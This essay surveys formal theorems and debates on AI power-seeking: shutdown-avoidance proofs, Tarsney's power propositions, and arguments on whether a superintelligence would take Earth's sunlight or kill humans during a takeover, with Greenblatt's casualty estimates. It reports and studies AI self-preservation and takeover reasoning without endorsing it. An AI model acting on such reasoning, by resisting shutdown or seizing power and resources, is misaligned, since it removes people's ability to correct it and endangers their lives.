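The second theorem also requires that the agent can't reach the states in question by some other action. Both theorems hold for every discount factor, and both proofs pair up goals. If a goal makes the smaller set of futures more attractive, swapping the names of the states produces a goal that makes the larger set more attractive, so the goals that favor the smaller set never outnumber those that favor the larger one.

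### A choice between shutdown and *n* alternatives

Consider an agent that can either shut down, which is one end state, or stay on and then move to any of three others. It cares only about where it ends up. Let the rewards for the four end states be 0, 1, 2 and 3. There are 24 ways to hand these out, and shutdown gets the 3 in six of them. The agent stays on in the other 18. If the rewards are exchangeable, meaning that every relabelling is equally likely, it stays on with probability 18/24, or 3/4. With *n* alternatives to shutdown,

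P(stays on) = *n*/(*n* + 1),

which is 99% when *n* is 99.

A more capable agent can reach more end states, so capability raises *n*. But the effect fades quickly. Going from three alternatives to 99 raises the probability by 24 percentage points, and multiplying *n* by a million after that adds less than one point. On this model, a vast system would resist shutdown only slightly more often than a fairly capable one, though it might be much better at resisting.

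The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Turner and colleagues show that for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward wouldn't walk into the ghost. Most of these functions are very different from the game's real scoring. This supports the earlier reply to LeCun and Pinker, since nothing in the model resembles a human instinct.

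Capability also affects power through what the agent knows. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a world where going left leads to two end states and going right leads to three. Two of the three on the right are nearly impossible to find, because each requires one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that hasn't found them has more options on the left, but one that knows all five end states has more on the right. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the power of the starting position is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows three end states, and 5/6 for one that knows all five. Learning makes the agent more powerful even though its surroundings stay the same, and it can change which direction gives the agent more power. So we may learn little about where a stronger system would go by watching where a weak one goes.

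An optimal agent doesn't always choose the action that gives it the most power. In another example from Turner and colleagues, going north gives a power of 3/4 and going north-east only 2/3, yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 because north would be a detour for most goals. An agent can also keep its options open by leaving things intact. Turner and colleagues expect an optimal robot crossing a room to avoid immediately breaking a vase, since a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

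### Dreamland

David Thorstad, whose criticism of the informal argument came up earlier, also argues against the theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and every state in it is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about keeping options open implies that most goals favour entering it.

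The small case shows how much this changes. If Dreamland has *m* end states and there are *n* outside it, the agent stays outside with probability

*n*/(*n* + *m*).

With three states outside, the figure is 3/4 when *m* is one, 1/2 when *m* is three, and 3% when *m* is 97. The figure falls because the modeller has drawn more states, not because the danger to people has changed.

Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender of the shutdown argument with two poor choices. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers could avoid the threat by teaching AI systems about it. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict behaviour, and the shutdown argument relies on it.

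I think the second option is better for a defender. The theorem prover from earlier would have no use for Dreamland at any size, because no state in it contains a new theorem. All *m* states have the same value to this agent, so we can count them as one. But many states of the outside world also differ only in ways that don't matter to theorems, and we can merge those too. The relevant count is the number of outcomes the agent values differently, which depends on its goal. So we can't treat *n*/(*n* + 1) as the probability that a real system would resist shutdown. The argument still supports the more modest point that an agent with strong preferences about the outside world will rarely find that shutting down serves them best.

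### Goals that nobody shuffled

Thorstad also objects to the shuffling itself, because the values an agent would have after a relabelling don't affect its behaviour. In his example, he could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 relabellings, a crime has the highest value. But the chance that he would commit one is nowhere near 3/4, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't raise it much. His upbringing didn't set his values at random, and he expects the same to be true of an intelligent AI system's training.

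This seems right as a criticism of any attempt to get a probability from the theorems alone. Turner and colleagues concede part of it. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems are more useful as a warning to people who know nothing about a system's goals, who shouldn't assume that it will accept being switched off unless they have evidence from its training that it will.

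A further objection is that the theorems concern shutdown and keeping options open, while the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they admit that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from someone else. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that an agent could seek power in their sense by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as best. This is because their definition of power averages over a chosen distribution of goals. If the distribution contains only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

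A system could resist shutdown without trying to disempower humanity, but its resistance would still make small mistakes in its training much harder to fix. If its goals turned out slightly wrong, people would expect to correct it by switching it off.

### Trained agents

Thorstad also objects that the models describe a "wise fool", an AI clever enough to overpower humanity yet simple enough to describe with a form of reinforcement learning that captures only part of human thought. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, partly answer this, since their result doesn't need optimal agents. They consider decisions made in ways that range from optimal to random, as well as choices that the agent learns by interacting with its environment. Many of these ways of deciding are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting such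 as the reward can redirect the agent's choices. If there are more ways to redirect the agent toward keeping its options open than toward closing them, most settings will produce an agent that keeps them open. This result covers far more systems than the original theorem did, but it still only counts settings and doesn't show which ones developers would choose.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind try to account for training when counting reward functions. They consider all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour during training would have been optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When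 the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can't get back to any state it saw in training. Training places no limit on how the agent values the new states, so swapping the rewards of two new states gives another goal that fits the training equally well. The proof then has three steps:

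1. Suppose shutdown is best under some goal. Shutdown pays its reward only once. If the agent could instead visit some other state repeatedly, and the discounted visits add up to more than one, then shutdown must carry a higher reward than that state.
2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward more than once by staying on, so shutdown is no longer best.
3. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* partners that don't. Leaving ties aside, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown.

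Here *n* depends on the agent's patience as well as on what it can reach. If the agent can enter a state and stay there, its discounted visits to that state add up to more than one only if it arrives within 22 steps when *g* is 0.9, or within 459 steps when *g* is 0.99. A more patient agent therefore has more states that count against shutdown, and so does an agent that can reach states faster.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, and their result depends heavily on some of them. They assume that rewards are never negative, so the agent never loses reward by continuing to run. An agent that lost a point for every step might do better by stopping. They also assume that training picks a goal at random from those that fit. The CoinRun agent's mistake about the coin wasn't random, because the agent was still following a simple rule that had worked every time in training. Real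 systems extend what they have learned to new situations in patterned ways, and those patterns might make the share of goals that avoid shutdown much higher or much lower than *n*/(*n* + 1). The theorem still shows that good behaviour in training can be compatible with a great many goals that would lead an agent to resist shutdown later.

### Which positions give more power

All these theorems assume that the agent adds up rewards over time. The philosopher Christian Tarsney drops that assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. His agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. It maximizes expected utility, and its utility function can rank the outcomes in any way. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. The agent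 has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney then asks what an agent with random goals would do. "Random" here means that no outcome gets special treatment, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Given two positions, one of which ranks higher, convergence is *weak* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher one, *strict* if it is more likely to, and *absolute* if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. He combines these with four definitions of greater power:

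| A position is more powerful if it offers | How strongly random agents converge on it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other position offers, and more (Proposition 1) | Strictly |
| Lotteries that extend the other position's in every direction (Proposition 2) | Absolutely |
| Every lottery that the other offers, and more, once some outcomes have swapped names (Proposition 3) | Weakly |
| Lotteries that extend the other's in every direction, once some outcomes have swapped names (Proposition 4) | Strictly |

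Proposition 1 covers survival. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery. If it survives, it can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also choose others. Free information is similar, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The convergence has limits, since the extra lotteries may contain nothing the agent wants. Proposition 2 describes something closer to money or computing power, which would help with whatever the agent was trying to do. Tarsney admits that this requires considerable idealization.

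Swapping the names of outcomes lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but the comparison is then less useful for predicting what an agent will do. In one example, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If A and B swap names, the lottery at the top becomes the first of the two at the bottom, so going down gives more power. But if goals are random, an agent is as likely to prefer A to B and go up as it is to prefer B to A and go down.

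The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent that would be better off in a more powerful position will accept some risk to get there, if the risk is small enough. He concedes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. One option rarely offers everything that another does, so his first two propositions will seldom apply exactly.

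### Two agents that want different kinds of power

Tarsney proves (Proposition 5) that no single scale of power can both rank every position and predict what random agents would choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and four are enough to show why no such scale exists.

An agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

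| | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard-to-please agent: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent uses the veto to remove the one bad outcome, which would still happen one time in six with the boost. The hard-to-please agent needs one particular outcome, and the boost makes it more likely than the veto does. So whether a random agent prefers the veto or the boost depends on which sort of agent is more common, and we can't infer this from the assumption of ignorance. To predict the choice, we would need to know something about how the agents came to have their goals.

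If the theorem prover would be satisfied by almost any future in which it keeps its servers, it mainly needs protection against a few disasters. If only the largest possible number of theorems will satisfy it, it needs the power to steer the world toward a very rare outcome. It has reason to seek power in both cases, but in the second it has much more reason to interfere with other people's plans.

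### When an agent could control almost everything

The disagreement between the two agents mostly disappears if one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents value absolute power at 1, the maximum. Nobody is likely to have it in practice, but near-absolute power is worth almost as much. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of controlling nearly everything. It may predict very little in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive options.

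Of all the formal results, this one comes closest to the question of scale, and the four outcomes can show how it works. Suppose each agent has the boost and could gamble it on an attempt to seize absolute power. A failed attempt leaves the agent with an outcome worth 0. The hard-to-please agent should try if its chance of success is above 1/2, and the easily pleased agent should try if its chance is above 5/6. Among many strong rivals, both chances might be tiny and neither agent would try. If an agent greatly outgrew its rivals, its chance of success could rise past 1/2 and then past 5/6, with no change in what it wanted. But an easily pleased agent that already had the veto would never gamble, however capable it became, because it already has everything it wants.

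The model's prediction for a very large system therefore depends on how much larger it is than its competitors and how satisfied it would be without seizing control. The first factor matches Bostrom's remarks about a singleton. The second gives developers something to aim for, since an AI that already expects a good outcome has little to gain from a risky bid for power.

Tarsney adds that one agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves it to others to work out exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower the rest. An agent might also simply dislike seeking power, which rules out absolute convergence, but if we knew nothing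 about an agent, it would be no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

Gallow's own formal results are weaker and partly suggest the opposite. As Thorstad reports them, if we assume little about the designers of AI systems, convergence holds only for a few goals: preserving options, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow doesn't think power-seeking belongs on this list. He argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. In that respect people would be like the vase in the robot's path. It is unclear how much this would protect them. An agent that preferred to keep its options open might still give up the option of interacting with humans in exchange for many others. Leaving less to chance could also be bad for people, since they are hard to predict.

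### Taking resources from the region where people live

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published one of the oldest of these models in 2015, and it is the one that most closely matches harm through resource use. Thorstad sets it out in detail. The model divides the universe into regions, one of which has people living in it. At each step, a superintelligent agent decides how many resources to put into each region and what to do there, and each region may return more or fewer resources than it received. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions.

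Thorstad uses the name "cheap lunch" for a way of acting in a region that always returns whatever the agent put in and sometimes yields extra. There are three theorems, which hold when the lunch can fit alongside the agent's best plan for everywhere else:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region, taking a cheap lunch there does its plans no harm.
- If the extra resources would also increase its utility elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
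- If the agent does care about the region, but the region's state can make a difference of at most *c* to its utility, every optimal plan still extracts resources whenever the lunch would add more than *c*.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into a useless X, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to maximize the total value of the 1s, and each region has a weight that sets how much a 1 there is worth. Suppose the human region has a hundred 1s with a weight of 0.9, and another region has a hundred 0s with a weight of 1. The agent destroys all hundred 1s in the human region and uses the energy to create a hundred in the other, losing 90 in value and gaining 100. It does this even though it values 1s in the human region nearly as much as 1s in the other.

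If the two regions swapped both their bits and their weights, the agent would drain the other region for the benefit of the human one. Thorstad objects that designers would naturally give the human region a high weight, and that the theorems give no reason to think they would fail. He also thinks designers could protect against extreme trade-offs by limiting how much utility the agent can get from any source, making it averse to risk, or having it estimate the probability that people would find an action morally acceptable and mark the action down accordingly.

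These suggestions would help if developers could reliably give an AI the goals they choose, but the model doesn't address whether they can. Even an agent that gives the human region a high weight in the toy world rearranges it to contain as many 1s as possible, whatever pattern the people living there would have preferred. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people would be unlikely to get what they want from such an agent, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's are independent of them. Thorstad correctly replies that this independence is an assumption that the theorems don't support.

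The third theorem suggests how scale could matter to an agent that cares about people only a little. The agent's concern is capped at *c*, but the benefit of taking people's resources grows as its technology improves, so it might spare them at one level of capability and not at a higher one. But growth could also have the opposite effect if each additional unit of resources is worth less to the agent than the one before. A very large agent would then have less to gain from the human region than a small one, and even a small *c* could be enough to protect the region.

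For an entirely indifferent agent, *c* is zero. Thorstad finds the result in that case plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to how he grinds coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from it that anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave people alone has to show that it would gain too little from their resources to make taking them worthwhile.

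## What it would cost a far larger AI to spare humans

An AI that wanted many resources could still leave people alone if it could get them all elsewhere. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed one of the most widely used neural networks of the 2010s, expects something like this. In his 2017 Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, he pointed out that space is hostile to humans but suits robots designed for it. Space also offers far more than the Earth's thin film of life, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He thought some AIs would stay fascinated with living things, at least until they fully understood them, but that most would find the opportunities in space more interesting.

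Schmidhuber gave a second reason in BCG's interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He said most creatures are mainly interested in others like themselves, because they can cooperate or compete with them. Frogs are interested in other frogs, and politicians in other politicians, so superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in each other. He added that people don't kill ants just because people are smarter, and that all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its humans.

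Neither reason is very reassuring. An AI's lack of interest in humans may not protect them, since builders who pour concrete over an ants' nest usually have no interest in ants. Schmidhuber's essay also predicts that self-replicating robot factories will "transform the solar system", which includes the Earth. If AIs watch for possible competitors, they will also have some interest in humans, because humans know how to build AIs.

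Nate Soares replies that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because it can harvest both. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he recalls from a calculation he hadn't checked in years that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, all life on Earth holds about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, and a machine that enclosed the Sun would collect that much in less than half a millisecond. The biosphere would therefore add a negligible amount of energy for an AI that had already spread through space. It would be worth more to an AI that was still confined to the Earth and in a hurry, which is the case Soares has in mind, because launching probes sooner would let the AI reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

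### The price of a little sunlight

The larger loss to an AI that spared people would be the sunlight they need. In *ASIs Will Not Leave Just a Little Sunlight for Earth* (2024), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its light. He estimates how much the AI would lose by leaving a hole for sunlight to reach Earth.

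The Sun's light spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it reaches the Earth's distance *d*, it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², and the Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². The Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)².

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, or a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to a stranger who asked, but he probably wouldn't.

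The comparison shows that a low price isn't a reason to buy. An indifferent AI that left the hole would give up some resources, however few, for no benefit. Yudkowsky adds that a man who spent his fortune on random things at $77 each would run out of money before buying three billion of them. There are far more possible things than that, so he would be very unlikely to buy any particular one.

Readers objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Someone who expected him to give a little money to the less fortunate would have been right. But Arnault chose the causes, and Yudkowsky claims only that wealth without a wish to help doesn't produce help. He says he is refuting one argument, that humanity will be safe because the solar system is so large.

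He also points out that an AI that did care about people would need only a tiny part of the Sun's output to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. As a fraction of the Sun's total output, that is equivalent to about a thirtieth of a cent of Arnault's fortune. The real figure would be higher, because growing food takes more energy than the food contains. The calculation leaves open the possibility that an AI would care slightly about people, in which case needing so little energy would matter a great deal.

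The sum also assumes that some AI would try to collect nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky adds a commercial argument to the general case for acquiring resources. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also find that the easiest plan was to build a hard-working one to serve it. His claim is about what the whole industry will eventually produce, so examples of modest AI systems don't refute it. But it does depend on companies still building new systems after the first powerful ones exist, and on modest systems not stopping them.

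### Trading with a party that could take everything

Perhaps people wouldn't need charity, because they could pay for their sunlight. Economists have a well-known result that seems to support this. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

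| Hours of labour needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| For 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| For 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| For 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| For 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia gives up two and a quarter buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only one and a half. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

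The law of comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains from trade, as Econlib notes in a discussion of AI and jobs. At a price of two buns per hot dog, Sylvania gets most of the benefit. At one and a half buns, Freedonia saves three hours and Sylvania saves nothing.

A more serious problem is that the law only compares trading with being left alone. Freedonia could also invade. Suppose Sylvania's land would save Freedonia two hours of work, even after counting the hours spent on the war. If Freedonia cared only about its working hours, it would do better by taking the land than by trading, even though trading would still be better than ignoring Sylvania. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who traded with Native Americans for generations but also took their land, because what Native Americans could produce on it wasn't necessarily worth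 more to the Europeans than the land itself.

For a superintelligence, sunlight plays the role of land. The AI would gain from leaving people their share only if they could turn it into something the AI valued more than what it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could. This seems right for an AI that surpasses people in every respect, but an earlier AI might lack the factories and robots to use the light as well as people do.

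### Ants, horses and cows

*We Don't Trade With Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do work worth paying for. It responds to people who conclude that a vast AI wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 would draw them away from foraging. One kind of ant colony can strip about 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass, which is more than the weight of crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also clean pipes or inspect the inside of walls.

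Ants have something to offer that people would gladly trade for. The trade doesn't happen because people can't ask the ants for it or promise to reward them afterwards. An AI could talk to people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply.

But ants can do things that people can't, and Grace concedes that people may not always be able to do things that AI can't. She thinks people will at some point be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to people if ants and people could communicate. People could still offer to move out of the way in return for something, as ants might leave a house for a plate of honey in the garden. However, an AI that cared only about its own resources wouldn't give up more of them for this than it would need to remove people by force.

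Horses are a better comparison for workers who communicate well enough but are no longer worth their keep. A horse could pull a cart just as well after the car arrived, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its hay, and many horses were slaughtered. Similarly, if an AI could do a person's entire job on one watt of power, it would never pay the person more than one watt's worth, and the person needs 100 watts to stay alive. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will always be least bad at some job, but not that the job will pay enough to live on.

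Some people object that humans haven't wiped out cows. Soares answers that nobody yet knows how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, he expects the number of cows to fall, as the number of horses did. Farmers also keep cows numerous in order to kill them, so cows aren't an encouraging example.

### People as a threat

Soares's second reason is that people could build a rival superintelligence. He thinks it would be easier for the first one to kill people than to watch everyone for signs of a rival project, especially if people tried to avoid being watched. It would also be easier than strengthening all its own infrastructure to withstand whatever people built next.

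In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues more generally that humans are a liability to an AI that wants to secure any goal, whether or not it dislikes them, because they can revoke the goal. But Clark concedes that the argument shows only that the AI has an incentive, not how strong that incentive is, so it doesn't predict what the AI will do.

How much an AI would give up by sparing humans probably depends on how strong it is. Carl Shulman, who also works on the risks of advanced AI, replied to Soares that several superintelligent police officers for every human wouldn't use much energy compared with the humans themselves. Even if they used ten times as much as the people they guarded, the total would be about a fiftieth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. An AI with the resources of a solar system could therefore keep people from building a rival with a tiny fraction of its energy.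 A new AI on rented servers would be the most vulnerable to humans, but it couldn't police eight billion of them.

People's ability to fight back also gives a weak AI a reason to leave them alone. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that anyone who learns that an AI intends to take them apart for their atoms will resist very hard, so the AI has to consider its losses from violence as well as the technical difficulty of using the atoms. He thinks AI systems might well trade peacefully with people instead. His argument is convincing when the two sides are roughly matched, as it is for human countries, which often find war more expensive than trade. It becomes weaker as the AI grows and can win more easily.

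Another reader suggested that an AI might spare its makers to protect its reputation. If it ever met other powerful AIs, perhaps from other stars, they might be reluctant to make agreements with an AI that had killed its makers. A third reader answered that such an AI would see humans as more like rocks than partners, and that breaking rocks doesn't hurt anyone's reputation. Sparing people would help the AI's reputation only if the other AIs considered killing them a betrayal, and nobody knows whether they would.

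### Why a tiny preference could decide

Paul Christiano, who once led research on language model alignment at OpenAI, thinks Soares pays too little attention to the quantities. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's total resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thinks the main disadvantage of sparing them is delay, rather than lost sunlight or biomass, because an AI that kept the Earth livable would have to develop its industry a little more slowly. He guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

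If an AI plans to spend ten billion years using the resources of other galaxies, it loses very little by starting a month late. The delay is less than a hundred-billionth of that time, however quickly the AI thinks.

Christiano concludes that even a tiny preference about humans, in either direction, would matter more than the resources at stake. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Human societies would willingly spend far more than that on the environment, on avoiding the deaths of strangers they mostly don't care about, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that made it, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care at all.

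He still judged in that discussion that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He just expected them to die for other reasons:

- Powerful AIs might fight each other. Going a few days faster barely changes what AIs as a whole end up with, but it could decide which of them gets most of it. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
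- A weak AI might kill many people while taking over, for example by carrying out threats, or because it couldn't be sure of controlling them in any other way.
- An AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to wait, or simply dislike people.

He thought an entirely indifferent AI might kill everyone incidentally for their resources, but he considered that less likely than any of these possibilities. Soares replied that his essay was meant to cover only the case of an indifferent AI, and that he didn't expect long fights over resources because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

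Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans. But he expects it to build an improved version of that thing, which he doesn't count as survival for the original humans. He compares the AI to people who want to preserve nature but would also like to end the suffering of wild animals. Their version of nature might be very different from the one that exists.

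*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this reply. An AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, including a wish for humanity to end. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. The page offers these as illustrations rather than predictions, and describes such a preference as unlikely in the first place.

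These examples are a good reason to doubt that an AI that cared slightly about people would give them good lives. They are a weaker reason to doubt that people would survive, since people survive in several of the page's other examples, though in conditions they would hate. Christiano's evidence is also limited, because humans are a single example of an intelligent species with slight concern for weaker creatures and, unlike AI systems, they evolved in groups where being considerate was an advantage.

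### An estimate in steps

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has used considerations like these to estimate probabilities conditional on takeover, which he defines as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. The estimates are his personal judgement, and he describes them as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent.

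He thinks that if such AIs had no motive at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. For example, the AIs might boil the oceans with waste heat. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually use. Giving up the Earth and keeping people in a shelter would take even fewer resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take the least, perhaps a trillionth.

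Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to spare humans. They might care about people for their own sake, or someone else might reward them for sparing us. The reward could come from an alien civilization they met later, or from a partner in an "acausal trade", a speculative kind of deal between parties that can't communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do in return.

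Greenblatt then puts the chance that a small motive to spare humans would not be enough at about 20%. An AI might be impatient. If it cared only about the next ten years, a month's delay would lose it almost 1% of everything it wanted, though he points out that such an AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. Several AIs might be racing each other and be unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get around to sparing humans, just as people and organizations rarely do well at tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work.

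Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of roughly 70% that a small motive exists and is sufficient. He adjusts this upwards because an AI might care about people a great deal, or might not want to expand quickly. He then adds the deaths from other causes:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
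| AIs that actively want to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | A quarter of people die in expectation |
| All causes | About 25% | About half of all people die in expectation |

"In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there were a 50% chance that everyone would die and a 50% chance that nobody would, half of all people would die in expectation, even though neither outcome would kill half.

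Readers disputed the figure for the takeover. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that once it had enough robots to manage without people, a lethal virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI that was steadily gaining power might only provoke a stronger response by killing people early. Other readers pointed out that the leaders of a coup usually want a population to rule, and an AI wouldn't need one. Greenblatt's partial answer was that coups also happen in countries that live off their minerals, which need very few of their citizens.

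Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and of something like extinction to about 25%. He also gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend even a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. Much of his remaining optimism therefore depends on parties nobody has ever met compensating AIs for sparing humans. Such deals are a weak basis for optimism, and a reader who gives them no weight should expect considerably more deaths than Greenblatt does.

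### Whether slight caring buys a fixed share

Greenblatt and Christiano both reason as though an AI that cared slightly about people would set aside a small share of its resources for them. One of Greenblatt's readers thought this was a mistake, because someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the galaxies an AI could reach might still be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI that slightly preferred people to survive might want that galaxy much more.

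Greenblatt answered that he had meant a stronger form of slight caring, in which one would give up a billionth of one's resources even after learning how much that billionth could do. He thinks this is a fairly natural way to care. Most people with a billion galaxies wouldn't exterminate a planet of intelligent aliens to gain one more. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of all matter wouldn't care in this way. Another reader thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share this human habit, because a general tendency to ignore absolute amounts would make it worse at many other things.

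This disagreement affects whether greater scale makes an AI less likely to spare people. Suppose that keeping people alive always loses an AI a billionth of everything it can reach, because of the delay. That is about 100 stars if it can reach only our own galaxy, and about a hundred billion stars if it can reach a billion galaxies. An AI willing to give up a fixed share of at least a billionth would spare people in both cases. An AI willing to give up at most 10,000 stars would spare them in the first case and let them die in the second. The earlier model in which an agent's concern for people has a fixed limit leads to the same result.

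### What changes as the AI grows

For an AI that cares only about its own costs and gains, sparing people makes sense if

value of trade + cost of fighting > value of what people use + danger from people.

While the AI is about as strong as humanity, all four are large. None of the arguments above shows which side of the comparison is larger at this stage, and the answer could change from month to month as the AI gains factories or allies.

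As the AI outgrows people, their work loses its value to it and it can defeat them more and more easily. They also stop being a danger, at least as long as the AI can prevent them from building a rival. The resources they use become a smaller share of the AI's wealth, but their absolute value doesn't fall. The Earth's sunlight is worth at least as much as before to an AI that has a use for all of it. An indifferent AI would therefore have a small reason to take the sunlight and almost no reason not to. The same growth would make it very easy for an AI that gave people a fixed share of its resources to keep them alive.

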